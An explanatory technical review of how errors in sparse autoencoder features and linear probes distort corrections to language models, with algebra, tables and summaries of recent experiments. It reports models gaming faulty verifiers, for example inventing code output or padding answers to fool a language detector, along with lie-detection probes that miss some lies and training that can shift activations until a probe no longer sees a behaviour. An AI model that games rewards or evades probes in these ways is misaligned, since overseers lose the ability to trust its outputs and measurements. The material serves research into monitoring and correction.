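# Errors in Sparse Autoencoder Features and Probes When They Are Used to Correct AI Models

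## How can a model's internal activity be used to correct it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, then post-train it on smaller sets of examples and judgements to make it helpful, honest and safe. In most post-training, the developer scores or ranks the model's answers without examining its internal activity, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make better-scoring answers more likely. A score carries little information about why an answer earned it, so models also pick up habits that developers didn't mean to reward, such as flattery or heavy formatting.

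Interpretability research, the study of the computations inside neural networks, offers a second source of information. A researcher can record the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, estimate from them which properties of the text the model represents, and use that estimate to change the model. Two common tools for this are sparse autoencoders and probes. Both make errors, and a correction based on a wrong estimate can fix only part of the problem or change the wrong thing.

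### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token, every layer reads a list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The list at one layer for one token is an activation, a vector *x* that typically has thousands of entries. An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "bar", which has the same activation in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal" because the words that settle its meaning come later. It therefore matters which token's activation is read.

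A single neuron, meaning one entry in one of the model's layers, is a poor unit to read because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Switching it off to suppress Korean would disturb the other three as well. Some neurons have one clear meaning, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they can sit in the same layer as the mixed ones, but they seem to be the minority in language models.

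The usual explanation is that a model represents a feature, a property such as "this text is French", as a direction in activation space. On this view, each direction generally involves many neurons, and an activation is roughly the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

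A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks can use these extra directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but fitted in all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Because the directions overlap, one active feature also looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because they are seldom active together.

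Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far their results from toy models carry over to real networks. Treating features as straight directions may also be too simple. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in them, concedes in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that representations have curved structure that current methods do not handle well.

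### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to do this. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(E x + a)

x̂ = D z + b

E and D are matrices, a and b are offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of *z* is a latent. The matching column of D, written dᵢ, is the direction that latent *i* contributes to the rebuilt activation x̂. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

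‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the latents, so that most of them stay at zero for any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The second term includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower that term by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, without making the latents any sparser. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Other SAEs penalise the number of active latents directly.

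That number is called L0. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* gives the usual formula, which counts the nonzero entries of *z* for each activation and averages the counts over the activations. Many researchers assume that a lower L0 makes latents easier to interpret, but Goodfire found this rule unreliable over at least part of the range. L0 varies a lot between SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs with 131,000 latents and an L0 of about 10. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. These SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The unexplained remainder is called dark matter.

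Templeton and colleagues call the SAE's units "features", as many papers do. The word "latent" is safer, because training an SAE to reconstruct the model's activity accurately with few active units doesn't guarantee that each unit matches a property the model represents. In the largest of the three SAEs, about 65% of the latents never became active over ten million tokens. A latent can also fail to activate on cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead, a fault called feature absorption.

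### Probes

An SAE learns from unlabelled activations, and someone has to work out afterwards what its latents respond to. A probe starts from the other end. The developer collects texts, labels each one as having or lacking some property (deceptive or honest, say), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind, the linear probe, is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid:

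p = σ(wᵀx + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The weights *w* define a direction, wᵀx measures how far the activation lies along it, and the sigmoid converts the result into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. Training chooses *w* and *b* to make the probabilities fit the labels. A probability above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. To score a whole text, the developer has to combine the scores of many tokens, most simply by averaging them.

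An SAE latent resembles a probe because it is also a weighted sum passed through a simple function, so Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Probes need little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work at Google DeepMind informed probes now running in the public versions of Gemini, where they screen requests for help with cyberattacks.

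### The feedback loop

Screening leaves the model as it is. Corrective feedback goes further and uses the reading to decide how to change the model's activations, training data, loss or reward. The loop has five steps:

1. Read the activations. The developer runs the model on a set of texts and records latents or probe scores.
2. Attach a meaning. The training labels supply one for a probe. For a latent, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate it and writes a short feature description.
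3. Choose a change: which reading to act on, in which direction and how strongly.
4. Apply the change, either while the model runs or during training.
5. Measure again, with the instrument and by watching what the model does.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested the reading steps on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and Dolci, an open dataset that pairs a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt. Before training the model to favour the chosen answers, they used an SAE to find what set those answers apart. Single latents were too narrow, so they grouped latents that tend to be active together and had a language model describe the groups. They then predicted which groups would become more active in the model's own answers after training. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9), or 58% when tied to one particular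 kind of prompt. Since the same SAE measured both the data and the model, this fit mainly shows that SAE readings of the data can predict later SAE readings of the model. The SAE had also revealed examples in Dolci that would train a model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model did score lower on safety after training.

A reading can act on the model in four places.

Steering edits the activations while the model runs. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) gives the standard form for an SAE, which replaces the activation *x* with x + αdᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α amplifies the property and a negative one suppresses it. The direction can also come from other sources. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between picking a direction from a ready-made dictionary and deriving a new one by contrasting positive and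 negative examples of the behaviour.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp a latent to a fixed value. They compute the reconstruction error x − x̂, set zᵢ to α, decode, and add the error back in. The result is x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, so the edit preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. They treat the decoder direction as the feature's representation because the encoder's weights, which detect the feature, may also reflect other signals. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect stops when the edit is removed.

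Developers can also use a model's internal activity during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The developer adds a penalty to the loss, such as λ times a probe's score. The training algorithm can compute exactly how a small change in each weight would change that score. Training may then lower the score by removing the behaviour, or by shifting the activations until the probe no longer detects the behaviour. Goodfire calls the second outcome a reasonable worry and says naive versions of this method do have this problem.

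Developers can also use readings of a model's internal activity to change its training data. They can remove the examples a probe flags, give them less weight, or relabel them so that an answer once marked as good is now marked as bad. They then train the model as usual on the altered data.

Finally, developers can use the reading to adjust the reward, the number that reinforcement learning pushes up. Bhalla and colleagues write the corrected reward as r′ = r − λs, where *r* is the original reward, *s* is a probe's or latent's estimate of how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets how much of that estimate to subtract. They reason that if the concepts are statistically independent, a reward can be written as a sum with one term per concept. Subtracting an accurate estimate cancels the unwanted term, but an inaccurate one leaves part of it in place or removes part of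 a term that the developer wanted to keep.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested such interventions on traits they had introduced themselves. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts to show a trait such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a tendency to bring up goblins, then intervened during training. Steering during training, correcting the reward and using a prompt that openly asks for the trait (so that the model doesn't have to learn to show it unprompted) all reduced the traits substantially, though the amount varied by trait. Deleting individual tokens worked less well on the diffuse traits. The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew exactly which trait to look for.

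### Misses, false alarms and what they do to a correction

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to stop agreeing with users' false claims. Of 1,000 candidate training answers, 100 agree with a false claim. A probe flags 90 answers, of which 70 are bad and 20 are accurate but warm in tone. The 30 bad answers it did not flag are misses, and the 20 accurate answers it flagged are false alarms.

The developer deletes every flagged answer and trains the assistant on the rest. The 30 missed answers still teach it to agree with false claims, so the correction is incomplete, meaning that part of the unwanted behaviour or its cause remains. The 20 mistaken deletions remove some friendliness that nobody objected to, so the correction is also partly misdirected, meaning that it acts on something other than its target. In the worst case, the probe responds only to warmth, and the assistant becomes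 curt but still agrees with false claims.

The effect of errors depends on how they are distributed as well as how many there are. If the 30 misses are scattered across all kinds of conversation, the error is random, and the assistant is exposed to less of the bad habit everywhere. If all 30 come from conversations in which the user claims to be an expert, the error is systematic, and the assistant may improve in every other setting but keep the habit with these users.

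Kramár and colleagues found both random and systematic errors in their probes. Probes trained on the same data from different random starting points varied a good deal in quality, and the team could reduce this random error by training many probes and keeping the best. Probes trained on short prompts also did poorly on long ones, which retraining from a new starting point does not address. One cause, in a probe that averages over tokens, is dilution, since 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 5,000 make up only 1% of the average. To address this systematic error, the team had to change how the probe combines its scores.

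In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained linear probes to detect lies by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, and tested them on several kinds of lie. When the model was instructed to convince the user of something untrue about itself, the probe reading from two-thirds of the way through the model caught 99% of the lies. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the share caught by the same type of probe at the same depth was 0.00 to two decimal places.

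Lowering the threshold, which normally catches more lies but also raises more false alarms, would not have fixed this probe. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked lie scores higher than a randomly picked honest answer, was 0.13, where guessing gives 0.5, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Another probe, trained on examples from that same test set, reached 0.95 by reading the activations at a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. The model's activations therefore carried a usable signal, at least after that question, but the first probe had learned a direction that did not match it.

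### Behaviour and goals

Developers often want to know whether a model that has stopped agreeing with false claims still has the goal of winning approval. A goal here means a disposition to bring about some outcome, inferred from how the model behaves across many situations, including ones where pursuing that outcome would require different actions. This definition does not assume that the model has conscious wishes.

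SAEs and probes measure properties of a model's activations on particular texts; they do not observe such a disposition. A latent that responds to deception may be active because the model is deceiving someone, or because it is summarising a spy novel. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

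Even calling a single statement a lie can require evidence from more than one situation. In one of the test sets that Moustafa and colleagues used, a model has learned a user's gender and has instructions to keep it secret. Its denial counts as a lie only because parallel tests show that it has the information. Establishing that a model has a standing aim, such as pursuing approval, takes considerably more evidence. After a correction, researchers can measure whether a probe's score falls and whether the assistant stops endorsing false claims in the tests. They can only infer from these results that it no longer pursues approval, and that inference depends on how well the tests cover the situations in which the aim would show.

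## How does an error in the signal become an error in the correction?

The harm from an inaccurate feature or probe depends on how the developer uses it. Editing the model along the wrong direction leaves part of the target in place and disturbs something else. Using the same direction in a reward may train a new bad behavior into the model. Fairly simple algebra gives the size of the error in each case and shows when more data would help.

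### Acting along the wrong direction

Suppose a model represents agreement with false claims as a direction *u*, and a probe has learned a slightly different direction *v*, perhaps because the agreeable answers in its training data were also warm in tone. Both vectors have length 1. Their cosine, c = u·v, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The probe's direction is then a mixture:

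v = c u + s w, with s = √(1 − c²)

Here *w* is a direction at right angles to *u*, which stands for warmth in this example.

If an activation contains an amount *t* of false agreement and no warmth, the probe's reading is v·x = ct. To remove the direction, the developer subtracts that reading times *v*, which takes away c²t along *u* and leaves (1 − c²)t. At c = 0.8, 36% of the false agreement remains, and the edit also shifts the activation by 0.48t along *w*, away from warmth. If an activation instead contains warmth but no false agreement, the edit removes 36% of the warmth and adds a negative amount of false agreement.

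A developer can cancel the target completely by using stronger steering. Subtracting (t/c)v reduces the component along *u* from t to zero, but it also moves the activation by t√(1 − c²)/c perpendicular to *u*. At c = 0.8, this side effect is 0.75t, three quarters as large as the correction along *u*.

| Cosine between probe and target | Target left after removing the probe's direction | Sideways shift when steering cancels the target |
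|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.33t |
| 0.8 | 36% | 0.75t |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.73t |
| 0.2 | 96% | 4.90t |

A cosine of 0.8 is a very good match in a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a developer who measured 0.8 could reasonably think the probe had found its target. How much the sideways shift matters depends on what the later layers do with *w*, which we can't determine from the algebra.

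A training penalty on the probe's score allows even larger errors. Training can reduce the score from ct to zero by shifting the activation 1.33t away from warmth, without removing any of the false agreement.

### Learning from wrong labels

A probe that selects training data or contributes to a reward is in effect labelling answers as bad or harmless. Let H be its hit rate, the share of bad answers it flags, and F its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers it flags. In the simplest case, these rates do not depend on the content of the answers: every bad answer has the same chance H of a flag, and every harmless one the same chance F. If each flag costs one point and a share *q* of the assistant's answers are bad, the expected penalty per answer is

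F + (H − F) q

With H = 0.9 and F = 0.2, the expected penalty runs from 0.2 for an assistant that never misbehaves to 0.9 for one that always does. The gap is 0.7, down from 1 with error-free flags, but fewer bad answers still mean a lower expected penalty. The factor H − F is known as Youden's index, J. At J = 0 the flags carry no information, and below zero bad answers are flagged less often than good ones.

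The shrunken gap can still matter when the developer subtracts the penalty from another reward. Suppose the original reward gives false agreement a bonus of 0.8 because users like agreement. A perfect probe's penalty would outweigh the bonus, but this probe's penalty subtracts only 0.7 on average, so false agreement keeps an advantage of 0.1. The developer can fix this by multiplying the penalty by 1/0.7 if they know the error rates.

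Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave a general version of this repair for training classifiers. In their setting, chance flips each label with a probability that depends only on the true class. They replaced the loss with one whose expected value on the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the true ones. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) writes out the formula. For a prediction *t* and an example labelled positive, the corrected loss is

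[(1 − e₋) ℓ(t, +) − e₊ ℓ(t, −)] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ are the probabilities that noise flips a positive or a negative label. For an example labelled negative, the signs swap. On one synthetic dataset, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. *Peer Loss Functions* points out the practical difficulty, which is that most methods of this kind need the flip rates, and estimating those takes clean labels, redundant noisy ones or further assumptions.

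The same kind of noise can affect the labels a developer uses to train the probe. In principle, it leaves the best possible ranking of examples unchanged, and *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telling gamma rays from other particles, notes that only the decision threshold remains to be found. Linear probes may not get this benefit. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) recounts a proof by Long and Servedio that standard training can produce a linear classifier close to random guessing, even when noise flips labels in both classes equally often. This is a worst case, but developers usually train probes with this type of method.

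Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived the matching correction for rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. If a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the developer replaces each reward R with (R − 0.2)/0.7. A pass is then worth 1.14 and a fail −0.29, so rewards average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. When the divisor J (0.7 here) is small, the correction magnifies chance variation and can make training unstable.

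These repairs assume that the error rates don't depend on what the answers say. Now suppose the probe responds partly to warmth, and the original reward gives false agreement a bonus of only 0.2:

| Answer | Share the probe flags | Bonus minus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, agrees with a false claim | 90% | −0.70 |
| Warm, accurate | 30% | −0.30 |
| Curt, accurate | 2% | −0.02 |
| Curt, agrees with a false claim | 10% | +0.10 |

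Curtly agreeing with false claims now scores best. No single rescaling of the penalty can correct the ranking, because even without the bonus the probe penalises warm, accurate answers more than curt, false ones.

### Looking for something rare

When bad answers are rare, most of a probe's flags can be wrong even if it has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are bad, and a probe has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 of the 100 bad answers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are right. For half of its flags to be right at the same hit rate, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.9%.

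The consequences depend on the kind of correction. Deleting 495 harmless answers at random removes 5% of the good data, which the developer may hardly notice. If all 495 come from the 1,000 answers written in a warm tone, deleting them removes about half of the warm answers. Relabelling them does more damage than deleting them, because the training algorithm then pushes the model away from good answers.

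The problem also gets worse as the correction succeeds. If training cuts the share of bad answers from 1% to 0.1% and the probe's error rates stay the same, only about 2% of the answers it flags are bad, so further correction mostly trains the model on the probe's mistakes.

### Choosing the highest score

Developers also use scores to choose, for example by generating many answers and keeping the one that scores best. Write the score as S = V + Z, where V is the answer's real value and Z is an error. If V and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected V for a given score lies on a straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of V and S divided by the variance of S. Since Z is unrelated to V, the covariance is simply Var(V), and

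expected V = mean of V + (S − mean of S) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

If the error varies as much as the value does, half of the gain from selecting answers by their score is real. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers scores about 4.6 above average, but its real value is about 2.3 above average. If the error's standard deviation is half the value's, 80% of the gain is real.

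This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant call this form regressional, because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Discounting the score by the right fraction corrects for this, and stricter selection still yields better players on average.

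Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal form is more serious, because the selection reaches cases where the relationship between score and value no longer holds. Suppose a scorer is exact on 999 answers in 1,000 and adds a random bonus between 0 and 10,000 to the remaining one. The highest-scoring of 10 answers has an average real value 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest-scoring of 100 averages 2.3 above. The figure falls to 1.2 with 1,000 candidates, because the winner is now often an answer that received the bonus, and to practically zero with 10,000.

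An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With light-tailed error, a very high score usually reflects a fairly high value plus a fairly large error. With heavy-tailed error, one enormous error is the more likely explanation, so the score gives almost no information about the value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail also determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless or harmful.

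*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what this means for reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalize a model for moving far from the original, as measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same outputs. The paper proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, this penalty doesn't guarantee a more useful model. A model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original and being no more useful, because it only needs to produce an enormously overrated answer occasionally. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the real value, relaxing the penalty lets that value grow without limit.

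The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a model. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. A probe's probability is bounded between 0 and 1, whereas its raw score, wᵀx + b, is unbounded. But a bound doesn't help with errors that depend on content. False agreement still scores highest in the table above, even though every penalty there is at most 1.

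The best-known measurement of overoptimization, now mostly of historical interest, is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Working with GPT-3 models, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward. For best-of-n selection, the true reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. It peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. Normal, independent error would never produce a fall, so, as Gao and colleagues noted, the regressional effect could not be the only cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that their formula for reinforcement learning, d(α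 − β log d), also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

### Experiments with faulty rewards

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program called a verifier checks each answer, for example by running tests on code, and scores it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. As with probes, passing a wrong answer is a miss and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. J is still 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

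In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled GRPO with content-independent errors. Subtracting the group's average reward cancels the constant F, so only J determines whether the trained model improves or worsens. Their analysis predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as clean rewards, but more slowly, and that a negative J drives accuracy to zero. When they trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial noise in the rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

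Such errors can do harm in practice. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on a maths benchmark when the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also note that random errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning when the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty.

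Errors that depend on content produced a much wider range of results. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task whose true answers can always be computed, and planted specific faults in the verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a certain formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark and caught up. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed them. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that fooled the language detector.

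Predictable acceptance of wrong answers was more damaging. When the verifier passed anything close to the true result, it soon passed almost every answer, and accuracy stalled because the models had nothing left to learn from. When it passed every answer containing "Certainly", accuracy also stalled, at 64.3% according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a verifier without these errors. The models had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, instead of the working that gave correct answers.

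Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded pattern is at the start of training and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. Training collapses when the pattern is common and the answers containing it tend to be bad. The overall error rate was a poor predictor of how training went. In one test, they had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the true answer instead of both. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, presumably because the reward pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

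These results suggest that when a probe is used to penalise bad answers, its predictable misses and predictable false alarms cause different faults. If the probe never flags a certain kind of bad answer, training can move the model towards that kind, which leaves the correction incomplete. If it always flags a certain kind of harmless answer, the model learns to avoid that kind, and the correction is misdirected. This is an extrapolation, since these verifiers evaluate answers, not activations. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment that is closer to using a probe. In it, researchers found a direction in the activations of Phi-4-mini that tracked cheating on coding tasks, then gave less reinforcement to answers that scored high on it. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of answers.

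Not every predictable error has such large effects. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a much stricter set of roughly a hundred per task. The original tests consistently passed the same wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang audited the wrongly rewarded programs and found real bugs in nearly half of them. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the strict tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, so the model was apparently repeating mistakes it already made rather than learning to exploit the weaker tests. The models were small and trained for only 400 steps, and Zhang does not claim that the results hold beyond that scale.

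In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found larger losses when the reference answers were wrong. They re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used as evidence that models can learn from entirely wrong answers, and found that at least 16% of the answers were correct. After they removed those, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers gave 9% lower accuracy on a maths benchmark than training on clean data. The wrong answers had come from the same model, so training rewarded mistakes it was already inclined to make. Human errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of 600 sampled database questions, and training on the uncorrected versions gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

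Zhu and Kang also tested one of the corrections proposed by Cai and colleagues, and it did no better than plain GRPO on data with 50% wrong answers. Cai and colleagues had reported that their methods held up under some content-dependent noise. The two findings could both be right if the methods handle some kinds of content-dependent noise better than others. A correction based on average error rates can work when a checker often rejects an unusual format, but it can't identify which questions have a wrong reference answer that the model is itself likely to produce.

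### Which errors does more data remove?

Scoring more answers with the same probe averages out only the errors that vary at random from one answer to the next. The probe described earlier flags 30% of warm, accurate answers and 10% of curt, false ones. With ten answers of each kind, the measured rates typically differ from those figures by 14 and 9 percentage points, so chance may hide the fact that the probe ranks the false answers higher. With 10,000 of each, they differ by less than half a percentage point, so the extra data reinforces the error and the training algorithm reliably prefers the false answers. Egashira and colleagues gave their models new problems at every step, some 32,000 in all, and training still stalled or collapsed.

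More answers do not help with rare targets either. If 15% of the flags are right among 10,000 answers, 15% are right among a million. In selection, more candidates make the results worse once the search is large enough to find answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

More data can also mean more labelled examples for building the probe, which reduces the error in *v* from a small or unlucky sample. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models, which barely beat chance on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved with more. But if the agreeable answers in the new examples are again the warm ones, the probe converges on a mixture of agreeableness and warmth. Warm, accurate answers and curt, false ones would separate the two, and a few hundred of these may help more than many thousands of the usual examples.

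An accurate external check can also limit the damage during training. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to turn most stalls into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the rewarded pattern, but alongside correct reasoning.

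## What does a sparse autoencoder fail to capture?

The calculations so far assumed that the developer already had a direction to act on. With an SAE, part of the target can escape before that point, because no latent describes it. With *e* for the reconstruction error x − x̂, every activation splits exactly into

x = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e

The offset *b* is the same for every token, the sum contains everything that has a latent, and *e* is a vector with no latents or descriptions. The share of dark matter is the average of ‖e‖² divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean.

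Some SAE error is inherent in the method. An SAE can use only a few latents per token, so it tends to drop weakly active features. Its dictionary also has a fixed size, which leaves no room for many rare features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had latents for only about 60% of them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites Templeton and colleagues' estimate that an SAE may need a billion latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

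### Making the dictionary bigger

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. Their encoder keeps the *k* largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at *k* and avoids the penalty on latent activity, which tends to make latents too weak. The error fell as the number of latents *n* grew, and the curve that fitted best had the form

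unexplained share = A n⁻ᵝ + c

The first term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the constant *c* does not depend on *n* and falls only a little as *k* rises. The published GPT-4 values give a *c* of about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. With 128 active, the formula predicts that an SAE of 16 million latents would leave about 23% of the variance unexplained, and one ten times as wide would still leave 21%.

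These figures come from a fitted curve, and nobody has trained the wider SAE. Gao and colleagues were unsure whether a constant should appear at all. They suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure other than a sparse sum of directions. The constant *c* is also not a strict mathematical limit. An infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct everything by storing a separate direction for every possible activation, although a developer would learn nothing from its latents.

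Gao and colleagues measured the effect of the error by running GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activation at one layer. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a commonly reported measure, the share of performance that the reconstruction recovers compared with setting the activation to zero. Even a poor reconstruction can score well on this measure because zeroing the activation damages performance so severely.

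### Linear and nonlinear error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found a great deal of structure in the error. A developer could mostly ignore the error if it were random noise. They used publicly available SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions of the error on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

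They first predicted the size of each SAE's error by fitting a weighted sum of the activation's entries to ‖e‖². This accounted for 70–95% of the variance, though the fit was worse in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the number of active latents or the length of the activation, did much less well. Large errors therefore occur in particular kinds of context, which a linear probe can identify. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant also gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on that token, so larger SAEs mostly have large errors in the same contexts.

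Engels and colleagues then predicted the error vector itself by fitting a matrix *B* so that *Bx* came as close as possible to *e*. This accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in *e*, depending on the SAE. The cosine between *Bx* and *x* was around 0.5, which suggests that the error did not simply come from the reconstructions being about 10% shorter than the activations. If it had, the error would have pointed along *x* and the cosine would have been close to 1.

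Features missing from the dictionary would make the error predictable in this way. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular feature directions, a linear map can pick out the ones the SAE lacks. Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and suspect that it consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned. The remainder, e − Bx, is the nonlinear error.

At one middle layer in each Gemma model, Engels and colleagues found that widening the SAEs by orders of magnitude, with L0 fixed, shrank the linearly predictable part of the error but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an SAE leaves 24% of the variance unexplained and the linear map predicts half of that error. The nonlinear error is then 12% of the variance. If a wider SAE leaves 18% unexplained and the map predicts a third of that, the nonlinear error is still 12%. At the other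 layers they checked in detail, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as width increased, although they had few SAEs to compare there. Allowing more active latents also reduced the nonlinear error.

Any regression splits a vector into a predictable part and a remainder, so the split might mean little. Engels and colleagues tested it in several ways. Across 329 SAEs, the length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error, as expected if the nonlinear error contained fewer missing features. They also took an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each error. The new SAEs left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained. The latents from the linear error were also easier for another language model to describe, by about five percentage points.

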